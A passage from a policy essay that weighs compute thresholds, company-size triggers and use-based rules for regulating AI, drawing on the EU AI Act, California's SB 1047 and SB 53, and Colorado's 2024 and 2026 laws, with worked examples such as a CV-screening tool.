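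Models trained with more compute also cost more to develop. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and earlier experiments, so developing such a model costs more than this. Few universities or young companies can spend that much on one model, so a threshold at this level exempts nearly all of them without a separate rule for small firms.

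Compute would also be harder for developers to game than a test score. A company could train a model to score slightly lower on one benchmark without making it any less dangerous. But using less compute generally produces a weaker model if the training methods stay the same.

Outsiders' ability to check the figure is limited. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that the regimes in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical check. Cloud companies could check the figure from their billing records, as the chip calculation shows, but each provider sees only its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre appears in nobody's records. Chips that securely count their own operations would close this gap, but Ansari cites an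 estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread.

Self-assessment can fail badly. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether they were covered, and few complied. A compute threshold is easier to verify than most alternatives, but someone still has to verify it.

### A crude proxy for danger

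Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk in three steps. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data such as the next word in a text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Researchers have measured the first step, described by scaling laws, in some detail. The other two are less consistent. On some tasks larger models did worse, at least for a while, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with an emergency.

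Errors build up along such a chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation at each of the three steps is 0.8 and that the errors are independent. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. That may be good enough for deciding who must fill in a form, but it is a poor basis for deciding who may release a product.

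Heim and Koessler draw the same distinction. They would let a compute threshold trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, such as security for the weights. The developer could drop those precautions if the tests found nothing worrying. They would use the test results to decide on costlier safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Koessler also co-wrote, rules out using compute to define when a risky activity may go ahead.

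The chain may not hold for narrow models. Executive Order 14110 set a second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether that made sense. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many laboratories, and researchers know much less about how these tools' abilities grow with scale. Pistillo and colleagues add that drafters would have to specify how much biological data a model must be trained on to count as biological.

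Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, went further and asked whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in a model's risk. She concluded that the thresholds of the time were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. She also observed that no model then in use met the executive order's criteria, which she took as a sign that its drafters cared more about speculative future risks than about the harms of models already on the market.

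Supporters agree that the thresholds target future models, and they defend that aim. The Transformer essay says that such thresholds are meant for "anticipated" risks, from abilities that models lack today but may soon have, and that other rules should deal with present harms such as racial bias or fake sexual images. Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that her essay lacked nuance about what compute thresholds are for. By April 2025, less than a year after her essay, two publicly available models had already passed the 10^26 threshold.

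Hooker ran the research laboratory of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay, but its practical proposals are milder than her verdict. It suggests thresholds that change over time, additional or alternative criteria, and clearer rules for counting operations. Heim and Koessler want much the same. The remaining dispute is over how much official attention should go to risks that nobody has yet observed. The primer warns that work on them could draw people and money away from harms that are already happening.

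### Efficiency gains and the falling cost of a capability

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute. Because compute is a cost, they already try to get the same result with less of it. Banks, by contrast, generally still want to grow, even though American law regulates them more strictly as they do and this distorts some of their decisions.

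Ball cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters. The ratio is uncertain because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and it compares parameters rather than training compute. Ball also described a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merges existing open models into a better one with very little new training.

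Heim and Koessler see this as ordinary progress and distinguish it from evasion. That is fair to the developers, but the regulator misses the model either way. A company could also structure its work to stay below a threshold, and Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals to monitor computing use below the threshold for that reason.

How fast a threshold loses its grip depends on the rate of improvement. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 is

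*t* = log 10 / log *r* years.

The table uses four assumed rates, from fairly slow to extremely fast.

| Assumed yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year, starting from 10^26 FLOP | Time to fall to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.8 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.6 years |

If Ball's Cohere example were typical and the two models had trained on equal amounts of data, the gain would be 18-fold a year and the time a little under ten months. But one favourable example is not enough to establish a general rate.

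If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, a slightly more efficient developer could reproduce it below the American line almost at once, and below the European line after the time in the last column. During that time the regulator has some warning, because it has seen the ability in a large model and can prepare for smaller ones. Compute thresholds are therefore better at catching a danger when it first appears than at following it as it spreads, and the Transformer essay claims only that they can catch it when it first appears.

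Hardware gets cheaper too. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At the slowest rate in the table, a capability that cost $70 million in computing would, after 2.1 years, need a tenth of the operations at half the price each, and so cost about $3.5 million. To keep covering the same danger, a threshold that once applied only to rich companies would then have to apply to far more developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which generally favours using compute as a point of control, says that progress in hardware and software will weaken many such measures.

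Improvements after training have a similar effect. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that current techniques can improve a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler give a range of 5 to 20 times and expect large models to gain at least as much as small ones, so the ranking of models by capability would change little. This would reassure a regulator who cares only about the leading models. It is less reassuring if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through producing a pathogen, because a small model that reaches that level is just as dangerous when more capable models exist.

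Regulators could allow for such gains by setting a lower threshold from the start. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that open models, whose weights anyone can download, may need a lower threshold for at least some duties, because other people can train them further and the developer cannot take them back.

### Which way to move the line

Everyone in this debate expects thresholds to need updating, but there are good reasons both to lower and to raise them. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower a threshold, so that it keeps covering the same abilities. There is reason to raise it if experience shows that models of a certain size are harmless, or if too many small companies come under the rule.

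The two approaches soon lead to very different thresholds. If a threshold was set at 10^26 in 2023 and efficiency improves threefold each year, a regulator who wants to keep covering the same abilities would need to lower it by a factor of 27 by 2026, to 3.7 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, a regulator who wants to cover only the newest and largest models would need to raise the threshold by a factor of 64, to 6.4 × 10^27. The two results differ by a factor of about 1,700, so a legislature that tells an agency to "update" the threshold without stating its purpose leaves the most important decision open.

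Ball thought both courses were bad. If regulators keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies, which in his view already took safety seriously, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities. If they leave it at 10^26, it gradually covers much of the industry. The second objection is hard to dispute. The first relies on large companies behaving well without being required to, and Anthropic's repeated changes to its own thresholds are a reason to want some outside check on even a careful developer. Ball himself would keep reporting requirements for the most compute-intensive models. He disagrees with Heim and Koessler mainly about whether the law should require anything more.

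Some researchers would build the adjustment into the threshold by using "effective compute", which counts operations at the efficiency of a fixed year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to calculate it. Efficiency gains differ between tasks, so the result depends on which task the regulator picks. Effective compute also doesn't account for better defences, which could make an old capability less dangerous.

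### How many models the lines will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds. They projected that the world's total computing for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when each size class received roughly ten times as much total compute as the class a tenth its size. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

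By the estimates they used, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. The table shows their median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
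| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

These are not counts of models that the European Union or California will regulate. They include models offered only in other countries, such as China, and some image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. But the underlying database lists only notable models and leaves out versions that other companies have modified. One company may also account for many of the models, which would make the burden on a regulator heavier than the burden on the industry.

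Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their predicted intervals. However, they had used data from those years to build the model, so this is a weaker check than forecasting new data.

They also considered a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, and a regulator could plan its staffing around that number. But this stability comes largely from the assumption that developers will keep dividing compute among large and small models as they did before. The threshold also stops covering older models as the largest models grow, whether or not anyone has shown those older models to be safe.

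### Computation at the time of use

A training threshold also misses computation done after training. A reasoning model can work through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can have any model attempt a task many times and keep the best result. Both use more inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference compute might make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it.

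Repeated attempts at a problem use very little compute compared with training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a 70-billion-parameter model makes 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the 6.3 × 10^24 used to train it. Adding this inference to the training total would therefore barely change it, even if the extra attempts made a real difference to the result.

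Whether a model crossed a separate threshold for inference would depend on how someone uses it. The same model could fall under the rule for one customer but not for another. Its developer couldn't work out its status in advance, so the rule would lose the main advantage of using compute as a trigger.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that performance plateaus as inference compute increases, and that getting past these plateaus takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it. The objection therefore applies most strongly to skilled developers, who know how to use the extra compute, and less to an amateur with an old model.

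Developers may also be relying less on ever larger training runs. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model released in 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25. One year's drop doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that the largest training run doesn't grow every year.

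Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that existing compute thresholds do not count inference at all, but still considered them useful for choosing which models to examine. The Transformer essay suggests counting reinforcement learning or inference, or adding a clause for models whose abilities match those of models above the threshold. It calls the clause "a bit of a fudge". The clause would close much of the gap, but someone would again have to test models below the threshold to find out which it covered. The European Commission's power to designate individual models works similarly and has the same difficulty.

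### Regulating the company

With a company-based threshold, the regulator doesn't have to classify each model. One version would cover the few companies that spend very large sums on AI research. Its supporters point to risks that arise before a model's release, from theft of its weights and internal use. Protection against both depends on the company's security and how its managers make decisions, and these tend to be the same for every model it builds.

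A developer could spend $3 billion a year on AI research and train 20 experimental models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, for a total of 8 × 10^26 FLOP, without any of them reaching the American threshold. A rule based on research spending would cover the company throughout, and its lawyers wouldn't have to check whether the law applied each time it developed a new version. A more efficient training method wouldn't change the company's status unless it also cut its budget.

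Revenue and research spending each have drawbacks as measures of company size. Revenue fits Ball's point about incentives, because companies want more of it and few would give up sales to avoid a safety report. (A later section examines how firms respond to size thresholds.) But revenue is a poor measure of AI activity, and research spending is much closer to the activity that creates the risk. Research spending, however, is a cost, like compute, so companies have some reason to reduce it or book it under another heading. An agency would also need rules on what counts as AI research and how to add up the spending of affiliated companies.

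Bommasani and colleagues considered general measures of company size mostly unsuitable. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can develop an influential and potentially risky model. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by head count compared with ordinary large businesses. The same measures could cover huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. For example, a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a ten-person AI team would exceed any plausible revenue threshold.

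They criticize customary measures that don't reflect how the AI industry works. A threshold based on AI research spending would leave out the supermarket chain, so it largely avoids the complaint about over-inclusion. The complaint about DeepSeek still applies, because if a small team can match the leaders cheaply, a rule based on spending will miss it for the same reason that a rule based on compute might. Using both triggers together does not solve this problem.

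Bommasani and colleagues are also critical of compute thresholds. They say compute should not be used alone and, if used at all, may work best as a first filter. Their main advice is to match the threshold to the purpose of the duty. A law meant to spare startups can use revenue or staff numbers, one meant to prevent misuse can use test results, and one meant to address widespread disruption can use the number of people and businesses that depend on a model. By that reasoning, company size is a sensible trigger for duties about security and internal use, which concern the organisation, and compute for duties that must begin before training.

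Three months after their report, California combined the two in SB 53. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with both a very large model and high revenue, so they would not cover the supermarket chain unless it trained such a model. A small developer that matched the leading laboratories with an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties as a frontier developer.

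## The case for broad rules based on use

Compute and revenue thresholds exempt most AI systems by design. Supporters of use-based rules point out that these systems already help decide who gets a job or a loan and whom the police visit, and that none of this requires a frontier model. Suppose a firm trains a CV-ranking model with 1 million parameters on 100 million tokens of old applications, and employers use it to reject thousands of people. By the usual rule of thumb, training the model takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP, about 17 billion times less than the European threshold for systemic risk.

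Michelle Daily, a lawyer and veterinarian, told a Colorado senate committee in 2026 that she had applied for scientific-writing jobs at age 60 and got no interviews. A career coach later told her that AI programs were rejecting her for having too much experience and the wrong range of degrees, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026). Her account relies on what the coach told her, not on an employer's records, so it doesn't prove that software was to blame. But applicants rarely see such records, which is one reason supporters want the law to require an explanation.

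### Why Europe starts from the use

The EU AI Act's recitals justify the high-risk list area by area. Hiring software is on it because it may have an "appreciable impact on future career prospects" and may repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against women or people with disabilities. Credit scoring is there because a low score can keep people from getting housing, electricity or a telephone contract. Police tools are there because the police have far more power than the people they investigate, and a mistake can lead to an arrest.

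In each case, the harm depends on the setting as well as the software. A program that sorts documents by similarity does little harm in a library, but an employer could use the same program to find applicants who resemble its current staff. In *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, and more than a hundred other organisations argued that significant risks come from how a system is used, not only from its design. They wanted more duties for the organisations that use these systems.

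The second argument is commercial. According to the recitals, diverging national rules would fragment the EU's internal market and leave companies unsure of their duties. With one rulebook instead of up to 27, a developer of hiring software can prepare one set of documents and sell in every member state. But a common rulebook can stop a country from setting stricter rules, as the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final text does let member states adopt laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.

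### A CV-screening tool under the AI Act

Suppose a small software company in Lyon wants to sell a program that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs into a common format. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants is profiling. From December 2027, the company will therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements before it sells the program.

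The company starts with risk management, which continues for as long as the tool is in use. It identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use and from misuse it could reasonably expect. One risk is that the tool marks down people with employment gaps, many of them mothers. The company could remove gaps as a factor and retest the tool, using a measure it chose in advance. It must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for that.

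The next requirement, data governance, says that training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Suppose the company tests the tool on past applications from 1,000 men and 500 women. The tool shortlists 200 of the men (20%) and 60 of the women (12%), so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. American enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the AI Act has no such figure. The company has to work out whether the gap reflects real differences in qualifications or the habits of the employers whose past decisions were used to train the tool.

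The company then writes technical documentation on the tool's purpose, design, data, tests and limits, and keeps it for ten years. The tool must log events automatically, which helps an investigator trace a disputed score. The company must also give employers instructions that explain how accurate the tool is and where it is likely to fail.

The design must allow for human oversight. A recruiter must be able to interpret a score, disregard it and stop the system, and should be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. How well this works depends on the workplace. A recruiter with two hours to review 400 applications has 18 seconds for each, and will probably accept most of the scores.

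Finally, the company carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the tool meets the requirements. For hiring software, the company does this itself, without an outside body. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (a label also used on toys and kettles), and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. It must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification, monitor the tool in use and report serious incidents.

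Employers have their own duties. They must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. They must tell applicants that they are using the system and, on request, explain its role in a decision that significantly affects them. Public employers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers need not. Fines can reach the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

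The main benefit is that somebody has to look for the gap between 20% and 12% before the tool reaches employers, and keep a record that a regulator can inspect. The main weakness is that the company selling the tool also decides whether the gap is acceptable.

### How broad the Act is

The high-risk list covers few of the ways people use AI. The European Commission says most AI systems in use in the EU pose minimal or no risk. The Act places almost no requirements on spam filters, video games, stock control and most product recommendations. It also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, systems developed solely for scientific research, and people's private use of AI.

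The list has gaps even within the sensitive areas. It includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance, and credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If the Lyon company launched its tool in early 2027 and left its design unchanged, it could probably keep selling the tool to private employers without a conformity assessment.

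The Act applies broadly, covering ordinary companies in many industries whichever model they use, but it imposes heavy duties only on a limited list of uses.

### Newsom's objection to SB 1047

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, used the same reasoning to argue against a frontier threshold in California. He objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, including whether it runs in "high-risk environments", helps make critical decisions or handles sensitive data. In his view, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also feared that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

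Only the objection about deployment supports use-based rules, since the worry about small models is an argument for a capability threshold. The deployment objection also fits poorly with the harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone planning to attack a power grid can run the model on a rented server, which isn't a "high-risk environment" the way a hospital is.

Newsom wanted some regulation of frontier developers. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified if it was based on evidence. He also pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

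Some observers doubted that Newsom had given his real reason for the veto. Gluck (2024) noted the staunch resistance to the bill from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom thought the bill was not comprehensive enough. The veto message can't settle Newsom's motives, but a year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less of developers even though it also has no test of deployment. This suggests that the weight of SB 1047's duties bothered him at least as much as its trigger.

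### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado passed a comprehensive use-based law, SB 24-205, in 2024. It applied to AI that was a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or housing. Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) compares the law's "high risk" trigger with the European one. The law required developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact.

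Governor Jared Polis signed the law "with reservations". According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), he warned that compliance would be complex and that a patchwork of state laws could hamper innovation and competition. He also objected to regulating the results of AI use "regardless of intent" (DLA Piper, 2024). This is a serious disagreement with the law's supporters, because a CV tool can disadvantage women even if nobody intends it to.

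A month later, the State of Colorado (2024) published an open letter from Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez. They wrote that local businesses feared a broad definition of AI and duties to disclose information in advance would raise costs, cause job losses and make it harder to raise capital. The three promised to focus on the riskiest systems, and on developers instead of small companies that only use AI, and to rely on investigations after the fact.

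Legislators twice failed to agree on a revision in 2025 and only moved the start date from February to June 2026. Polis set up a working group that October, and it published its proposal in March 2026. The legislature adopted the proposal nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the old law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A court order then suspended enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. The lawsuit added pressure, but it can't explain the revision's main design, because the group had already published its proposal.

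The new law, SB 26-189, passed the two chambers by a combined vote of 91 to 7, and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. He said it would "boost Colorado innovation and entrepreneurship", according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026). Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence working group agrees on framework to replace Colorado law* (2026) reported that a large technology company that decided to leave the state had cited the AI rules as a concern.

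Businesses and politicians expected the 2024 law to be costly, but it never took effect, so nobody knows what it would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented.

The table shows how the three laws would treat a CV-screening tool.

| | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 law | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings the tool under the law | Intended for filtering or evaluating applicants | A substantial factor in the decision | Materially influences the decision |
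| Main duties before use | Risk management, data checks, conformity assessment | Care to avoid discrimination, risk management, impact assessment | Documentation from developer to employer |
| Notice to applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After a rejection | Explanation on request | Explanation, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
| Start | December 2027 | Repealed before it took effect | January 2027, unless the xAI case delays it |

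The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) counts a tool's output as a material influence only if it is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. If a tool ranks 400 applicants and the recruiter reads only the top 40 CVs, it has clearly affected the other 360 people. Its effect is less clear if the recruiter reads all 400 and independently reaches the same result. Witnesses at an October hearing on the draft rules disagreed about this situation, according to The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

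As written, the right to human review is fairly demanding. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not simply default to the system's output. Daily told the committee that the bill was not ideal but would have made a difference in her case. However, employers have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company with 5,000 rejected applicants may argue that it doesn't have to review them all.

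Business groups didn't get everything promised in the 2024 letter. The law still requires advance notices, places most duties towards applicants on deployers, and has no general exemption for small employers. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft rules go beyond the statute. He asked for at least twelve months after the rules are final before the first duties take effect.

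Consumer advocates lost more. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supported stronger rules, lists the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general among the provisions removed. The new law also exempts many health-care organisations from most duties outside employment and treats insurers that follow existing state rules on algorithms as compliant. The statute lists essential government services among its covered areas, but the attorney general's department has said that the law does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

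Without impact assessments, group discrimination is harder to find. A woman rejected by the Lyon company's tool could correct an error in her employment history and ask for a human review. But she couldn't tell from one rejection that the tool shortlists 20% of men and 12% of women, and the new law doesn't require anyone to calculate those rates. If she found out, she could sue under state anti-discrimination law, which still applies. Holland & Knight (2026) point to a provision that voids contract clauses in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for the other's discriminatory use of such tools. That gives both the developer and the employer a reason to test for discrimination, though it doesn't require them to.

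### Different harms, different rules

Use-based rules work on organisations that operate openly and have something to lose, such as employers, banks and hospitals. They do little to stop a criminal gang from attacking a power company, because the gang will ignore any requirement to write an impact assessment. A frontier threshold can require the developer to put safeguards in place before the gang gets access, but it does not cover a CV-ranking model with 1 million parameters. Neither side's best examples therefore count against the other side's rule. Newsom was right that SB 1047 ignored deployment, but this was a weak reason to reject it.

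Some governments already have both frontier laws and broad rules based on use. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) describes frontier laws and laws like Colorado's as separate tracks, and notes that Connecticut's SB 5 combines rules for automated employment decisions with provisions on frontier models. California has SB 53, a frontier law, and rules that will require businesses to notify people when they use automated technology for significant decisions. The EU has had both in one act from the start.

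Even together, the two kinds of rule can miss some models. For example, a small model further trained on virology data could fall below every compute threshold and have no use that the rules list.

### Where the two compete

The most practical conflict is over staff. Colorado's legislature set aside $46,190 for its new law in the first budget year, assuming the attorney general's department would need another 0.4 of a full-time post. That is about 16 hours a week to oversee employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and schools across the state. If the same office also had to question a frontier developer about its safety framework, one investigation could easily take all of that time. In the EU, the Commission supervises general-purpose models and national authorities supervise most uses, but the two are likely to compete for the same people.

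Legislators' attention is limited too. Colorado's legislature spent parts of three years on a single AI law. Arguments for one kind of rule can also help defeat the other, as in California, where Newsom's veto left the state without a frontier AI law for another year.

The two approaches also conflict over general-purpose models, which have no single use. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. Under the AI Act, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider, with all the duties of the company in Lyon. But the recruiter's employer can't check whether the training data is representative, because it has never seen the data. The model's developer has the data, but can't test the model for every decision someone might use it to make.

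Colorado exempts chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, as long as an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. This spares the developer an impossible task. The recruiter's employer probably still falls under the law, because the exemption does not apply once somebody intends to use the chatbot for hiring. But the policy will stop few recruiters, and a developer that never offered the chatbot for hiring has no duty to give the employer documentation.

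A legislature could require developers to test their models for bias in common uses such as hiring and lending. That would help thousands of employers who can't do the tests themselves. It would also make any general-purpose model more expensive to release, including small ones that no frontier threshold covers. Developers might have to move some staff to this testing from their work on dangerous capabilities.

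## The case that early, poorly informed rules stifle innovation

Most opponents of new AI rules accept that AI can do harm, but they argue that bad rules do harm too, and that this harm is harder to see. If a start-up abandons a diagnostic tool because it can't afford the paperwork, patients go without the tool and never learn that it might have existed. Legislators who act early are more likely to cause such losses, because they have to guess which systems will be dangerous and which safeguards will work.

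Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made this argument in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. According to Tech Policy Press, he counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he objected to laws that dictate business practices in advance to avert possible harms. ANSA (2024) quoted him as saying "we are killing our companies" about the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The number of laws, the number of regulators and rules set in advance are separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the others.

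### Compliance costs and company size

Some compliance costs barely depend on how much a company sells. If a rule required every developer of hiring software to spend €150,000 a year on a compliance officer, lawyers and testing, that would be 15% of revenue for a company with €1 million in sales and 0.015% for one with €1 billion. If both had a 10% profit margin before the rule, the small company would go from a profit of €100,000 to a loss of €50,000, while the large one would still make €99.85 million.

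Real costs are rarely this fixed. The large company may sell 20 products that each need their own documents and tests, which would bring its bill to €3 million, still only 0.3% of its revenue.

More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge, according to Lawfare. The figure covers regulation in general, so it doesn't measure how much of the burden comes from AI law.

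A legislature can solve much of this problem by exempting small companies. California's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, so the company with €1 million in sales would pay nothing. The EU's high-risk duties apply to companies of every size, although the maximum fines are lower for small ones. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against Europe's rules on hiring software than against the American frontier laws.

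### Legal uncertainty

A company may also hold back a product because it can't tell what the law requires. Suppose a start-up spends €300,000 a month and waits six months for official guidance before it launches. The wait costs €1.8 million, twelve times the yearly compliance bill in the example above, even if the rule turns out not to apply.

Draghi returned to this point in September 2025. Developers need large amounts of public web data to train models, and he said that legal uncertainty over its use "creates costly delays" (geopolitique.eu, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, 2025). He called the AI Act another source of uncertainty. But according to the European Commission's transcript, he also said that its first rules had caused no major complications, and that codes of practice and official guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities. He wanted to pause only the next stage, the duties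 for high-risk systems, until their drawbacks were better understood.

Dozens of European start-ups and investors had already asked for more time in an open letter in June 2025, Sifted reported. In July, the heads of some 40 companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, according to PYMNTS. Several of these companies are very large, so the burden on small firms can't have been their only concern.

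ITIF's *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from an American technology think tank, gives two examples of rules stifling innovation. Meta withheld its latest model from the EU, citing regulatory concerns, and the American start-up Scale AI chose London for a headquarters. When Meta made its decision, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still about a year away, so if the Act played a part, Meta was reacting to what the rules might require.

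Clear guidance reduces uncertainty, as Draghi acknowledged, but a pause may not. While the EU debated whether to postpone the high-risk duties, the company in Lyon with the CV-screening tool had to choose between preparing and waiting without knowing whether the deadline would move.

### Definitions that go out of date

A law also has to describe the technology it regulates, and an early description may soon be wrong. Draghi's report cited the AI Act's compute threshold as an example, noting that some of the most advanced models already exceeded it. This is a weak example, because the Commission intended the threshold to capture the most advanced models. The threshold becomes outdated later, when ordinary models exceed it too.

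Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, but such a ban would be hard to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI and describes himself as cautious about new regulation, asks whether it would apply if a developer used a coding agent to improve its training software, or if the agent ran experiments and selected the best results. A broad definition could outlaw everyday programming, but a narrow one might miss the activity that worries people.

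Regulators who don't understand the technology will make more of these mistakes. The Centre for European Reform (2024) warned that even private companies in the EU were struggling to find people with AI skills, and that existing regulators might make poor decisions as a result. It also criticised the AI Act for giving the Commission significant power to change important parts of the law. Companies can't rely for long on a law that an agency can easily change, but without that power the definitions would go out of date faster.

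### Barriers that protect incumbents

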